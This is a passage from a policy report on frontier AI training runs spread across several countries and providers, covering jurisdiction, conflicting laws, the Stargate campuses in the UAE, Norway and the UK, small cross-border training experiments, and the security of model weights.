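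Data parallelism also puts a full copy of the weights in each host country. A government that took over a campus there could, in principle, take the model. The developer can encrypt stored weights and plan to erase them, but the chips need them in usable form during training.

Only the United States can readily put legal pressure on the company that directs all three campuses. It can order the managers to produce records, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 American investigators can demand data that a US company controls, even data stored abroad. But the federal government doesn't license training runs, so it can't stop one by withdrawing a licence. To stop a run that broke no law, it would probably have to rely on emergency powers, and the developer could challenge that in court.

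Nobody in the example can inspect all three campuses on their own authority or compare the developer's total with independent records from all of them. Norway and the UAE could each check the electricity use of their own campus, but each would see at most about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and neither has a duty to tell the other.

Some proposals would give an outside authority a direct way to stop a run. Sastry and 18 colleagues discuss chips that an authority could restrict remotely, and training runs that can proceed only if several parties consent, though they disagree about which of these ideas would be desirable. Requiring consent from several parties would suit a run across three countries, since each host country could be one of those parties, but any of them could then block the others.

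A training run would be harder to regulate without a single developer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes a run that one company coordinates from one in which volunteers contribute machines and no central organisation controls the result. A fully decentralised run would have no headquarters for a home country to regulate, and if one site were closed, the network would just reorganise itself. The paper notes that no project had achieved full decentralisation by mid-2025.

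### Conflicting duties

Most differences between these laws aren't true conflicts, because the developer can follow the strictest one. A developer that meets New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents also meets California's. If EU law requires developers to respect authors' opt-outs and American law doesn't, the developer can respect them everywhere. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), a competition case, finding no conflict where a company could comply with both countries' laws.

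A conflict arises when one state requires what another forbids. American investigators might order the developer to hand over logs from the Norwegian campus that contain personal data. The EU's data protection regulation, which Norway applies through the EEA, restricts transfers ordered by a foreign court or authority unless an international agreement covers the order. The developer may then have to find another legal basis for the transfer or choose which law to break. In the UAE example, if the government ordered the operator to surrender the GPUs and the American licence prohibited handing them to anyone else, the operator couldn't comply with both.

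Developers can reduce these risks by keeping personal data out of logs, writing the licence conditions into the lease, and storing the main records in one country. Each measure simplifies the developer's legal work, but keeping the main records in one place also leaves the other host countries with less to inspect.

### Before the model is released

The EU has the least power over a model during training. The European Commission explains that the AI Act doesn't cover research, development and prototyping before release, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for those purposes before they are placed on the market. A model trained in the UAE and never offered in the EU doesn't come under the Act. AI systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes stay outside it even after release.

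This is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission, which can arise before pretraining begins. A developer could argue that it has nothing to notify, because its experiment is not yet a general-purpose model under the law. The Commission would presumably answer that a provider planning an EU release has to notify anyway. The sensible reading is that the duty covers models the developer intends to sell in the EU. But a developer can easily change its plans, and if it says it hasn't decided where to release the model, that is hard to disprove.

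A model can also affect the EU market without being placed on it. Suppose the developer keeps the large model on its three campuses, distils it into a smaller one and sells only the smaller one in Europe. Because the Commission's count excludes the computing used to train the larger model, the developer may not have to disclose anything about the 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP run.

California's duties already apply at this stage, so for the three-campus run the state is the only authority outside the host countries with a clear claim to safety information before release. But the state has no list of the campuses, so it would usually learn of a problem in Norway or the UAE only from the developer.

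## Has a frontier run crossed a company or national border?

No developer has publicly documented a frontier pretraining run that spanned two countries or the facilities of two owners. Even NVIDIA's 1,000 km test stayed within the United States and Oracle's datacenters. Researchers and volunteers have trained much smaller models across borders. Large campuses now under construction in the UAE and Norway could host part of a frontier run, but their owners mostly describe them as places to serve customers.

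### One developer, several providers

OpenAI trains frontier models at Oracle's site in Abilene and on Microsoft's Fairwater machines, but it has not said that any single run used both. OpenAI describes a network that connects about 131,000 GPUs through only two layers of switches, which is a design for one site.

Both sites use Nvidia's GB200 chips, so they would be easier to join than most sites run by different providers. Anthropic has used Google's and Amazon's own chips, which need different software. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists differences in chips, memory and software among the obstacles to training across institutions.

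No published frontier run has joined machines operated by two different companies. Meta may have come closest. SemiAnalysis believed in 2025 that Meta was linking its own campuses in Ohio with leased ones. If Meta trained Muse Wonder on both, the run used buildings with different owners, but Meta probably controlled all the machines.

### Small runs that did cross borders

In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) describe training one model with 0.6 billion weights on public supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States. The machines are up to 7,400 km apart, and each is run by a different institution. The team used a form of DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges.

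Public supercomputers start jobs from a queue, so the sites couldn't start on demand. The team's software let sites join and leave between rounds and leased them the training data in blocks. When a site dropped out, its unfinished blocks went to the others. Sites left four times in 23.8 hours, and the system reclaimed 1.2% of the blocks without losing any or training on any twice.

The machines also ran at different speeds. With equal batches, the fast Dutch site finished 127 seconds early and sat idle for 75% of the round. Giving it more data per step cut the idle time to 8%.

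The model trained across three sites had a perplexity of 34.7, worse than the 28.2 of the same model trained only on the Dutch machine. A run on the Dutch and Finnish machines reached 37.5 and took almost 20 hours, compared with less than six for the single-site run. The Dutch machine finished the three-site run alone, which may partly explain why that run beat the two-site one. Palanciyan and colleagues call cross-site pretraining "operational rather than competitive".

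*BOOM* (Ciccone, 2025) describes a larger European project that had not yet crossed a border. The team planned to train a 14-billion-weight model at three or more institutions and had completed a warm-up on 400 GPUs of one Spanish supercomputer. The slides list the obstacles to adding other supercomputers: jobs stop after 24 to 72 hours, computing nodes generally lack internet access, and the chips come from different makers and generations.

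The team wants several machines anyway because its grant is too small for the full run. The warm-up took 21 days and about 200,000 GPU-hours, and covered 2.5 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens. At that rate, the whole run needs about 890,000 GPU-hours, and the grant was for 250,000.

The table compares these runs with Llama 3.1 405B, using the formula of six FLOP per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Location |
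|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palanciyan and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 1.4 × 10^19 | Three countries |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Five countries |
| BOOM, as planned | 14 billion | 11 trillion | 9 × 10^23 | Spain so far |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 406 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10^25 | One building |

Some projects use machines in several countries without running a single training job across them. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) translated pretraining data into 36 languages on supercomputers in Italy, Spain, Finland and Norway. Translation splits easily into separate jobs, so the use of machines in four countries is not evidence of cross-border training.

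### The campuses abroad

The largest project is in Abu Dhabi, where the UAE and US plan a campus of up to 5 gigawatts. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. Oracle also hosts OpenAI at Abilene, so these two sites are perhaps the most likely pair for a cross-border frontier run.

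Reports from October 2026 disagree about progress at the site. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 megawatts as almost finished. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) called progress unclear and said that everything beyond the first phase was still only planned. If the site matched Fairwater Atlanta's ratio of computing to electrical power, 200 megawatts could supply about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is slightly more than was used to train Grok 4, so the site might soon be able to train a model of that size by itself.

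Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon datacenters in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and an Iranian military video in April presented Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a likely switch for the rest of the project from one campus to a network of sites across the country, some underground. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Such a network would give the UAE a reason to train across sites within its own borders. The National warns that splitting clusters can reduce performance, though the sites would be close enough for fast links to keep the loss small.

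The partners describe several purposes for the campus. Converge Digest lists quick responses to users and scientific discovery. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said it could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive presents AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). UAE Preferred's promotional page *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* describes the site as computing for US companies. None of these descriptions rules out training or mentions a run shared with another country.

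In July 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a site near Narvik planned with the cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker to have 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would support AI progress "for Europe, in Europe". By April 2026, Microsoft had agreed to rent more than 30,000 GPUs there from 2027, and OpenAI said it would use computing in Norway through Microsoft, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. OpenAI had considered leasing about half the site but found it cheaper to buy through Microsoft's cloud, where it had already committed spending, as Liberal.gr's *CNBC* relays. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reported building contracts for 100 megawatts, with completion planned for 2027.

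Stargate UK has made the least progress. OpenAI had planned to explore using up to 8,000 GPUs, with room to grow to 31,000. The project was meant to provide local computing for public services and national security, according to City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*. Even 31,000 GPUs would be less than a third of the number Meta used for Llama 4. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found no planning applications or construction for it at Cobalt Park, the only site the partners had named.

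### What a developer would gain

A developer short of power at home can train the whole model abroad, or join a foreign campus to a domestic one. Joining them helps only if neither campus is large enough for the run on its own. The UAE is attractive because state-backed bodies plan power stations, transmission and much of the demand together, while US projects can wait years for a connection. But even there, the 5-gigawatt campus at full load would use about a quarter as much electricity as the whole country consumed in 2025, so a developer planning a 10-gigawatt run might need campuses in both countries.

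A run that spanned an ocean would need an undersea link. Epoch AI compares the 6 petabits per second in its 10-gigawatt plan with MAREA, a transatlantic cable that carries 200 terabits per second. A tenth of MAREA's capacity could send the gradient of a trillion-weight model in 0.8 seconds, and the chips could keep computing for most of that time. The gradient in Epoch AI's plan would take almost six seconds on the whole cable, which is longer than the training step.

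Abilene and Abu Dhabi are also about 13,000 km apart, so a signal takes at least 65 milliseconds to travel between them. If each training step takes five seconds and waiting can add at most 5%, the chips can wait for no more than three crossings per step. Low-communication training would remove both problems, but it might make the model worse.

Subsidies can attract a campus, but they give a company no reason to split a run unless a government requires some training to happen locally. The UK offered planning help, grid access and relief on energy costs from 2027, but OpenAI still paused Stargate UK, according to Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs*. The UAE, by contrast, agreed to invest in Stargate's American datacenters and cut its AI ties with China in return for access to US chips.

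Regulation seems to affect where developers build. OpenAI said it would go ahead with Stargate UK when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. Copyright was a particular concern. But Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that blaming regulation was "laughable" when Europe has similar copyright issues. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, suspected that OpenAI was reducing its risks before a stock market listing and perhaps pressing ministers for support.

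Even taken at face value, OpenAI's complaint is a reason to avoid a country altogether. A developer worried about British copyright law would gain nothing by putting a fifth of the training data on a British campus. Laws that apply where a model is sold, such as the EU's AI Act, would cover the model wherever it was trained.

The UAE is also a poor place to escape American oversight. OpenAI says Stargate UAE was "developed in close coordination with the U.S. government" (ETCentric, *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*). The campus builds on an agreement between the two governments (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025), and the developer needs American licences for its chips.

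### Guarding the weights in two countries

With data parallelism, each site updates its own complete copy of the weights. But *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the think tank RAND, advises developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. A second campus also increases the number of staff with physical access.

A trillion 16-bit weights take up 2 terabytes, which a thief could send over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. Security teams that look for unusually large transfers may have trouble spotting the theft at a site built for joint training, because the site sends that much data to its partner at every synchronous step. They could still watch for traffic to other destinations, but would have to trust the partner's security team to do the same.

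If a developer split the model's layers between sites, no site would need a complete copy. *Agora* describes a run in which 330 machines joined and left over 40 days to train a model with 8.6 billion weights, each holding only one stage of it. The method worked over the internet, but the model was far smaller than those at the frontier. Complete copies also protect the developer against the loss of a campus, so a developer training partly in the Gulf would have to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of a missile strike.

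Each extra company also complicates the contracts. At Narvik, OpenAI would be using Microsoft's cloud service in Nscale's datacenter. If someone stole the weights, the three companies could dispute whose software, staff or building had failed, unless they had agreed beforehand who would pay. Partners can also change their plans. Microsoft withdrew from Nscale's site in Loughton, near London, after the grid connection was delayed to the 2030s, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). In November it also gave up an option to more than double its contract with Nscale in Texas, according to *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026). Any such decision could disrupt a run that needed all of a developer's sites.

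### Why a group of countries might do it

Governments that want their own frontier model have different reasons to cross borders. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, estimates that the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power. It argues that mid-sized economies can't overcome that lead through national efforts alone and proposes a multinational partnership.

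Such a partnership would struggle to match a frontier run on existing public machines. Ciccone lists seven European supercomputers with about 71,000 AI chips in total. If every chip were as fast as an H100, which the older ones are not, and all seven machines worked on one model for 100 days at 30% of peak speed, they would perform about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Under Epoch AI's rule for DiLoCo, splitting the run across seven sites would make it equivalent to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP at a single site, about a quarter of Grok 4's total. The run would also keep other researchers off the machines for more than three months.

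The partners would therefore have to build at least one new campus. A single campus would be simpler to run and easier to guard, but the other partners might worry that the host could cut them off after an election or a quarrel. If each partner had a campus with a complete copy of the weights, none could be cut off. Governments might insist on those extra copies for this reason, although a company would see them as a security problem.

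Separate campuses would also let members keep health or tax records at home, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests could make international cooperation easier. But the project would be only as secure as its least careful member. Partners who trusted each other less could give each country only some of the layers, so that none could run the finished model alone, but any member that left could then take part of the model with it.
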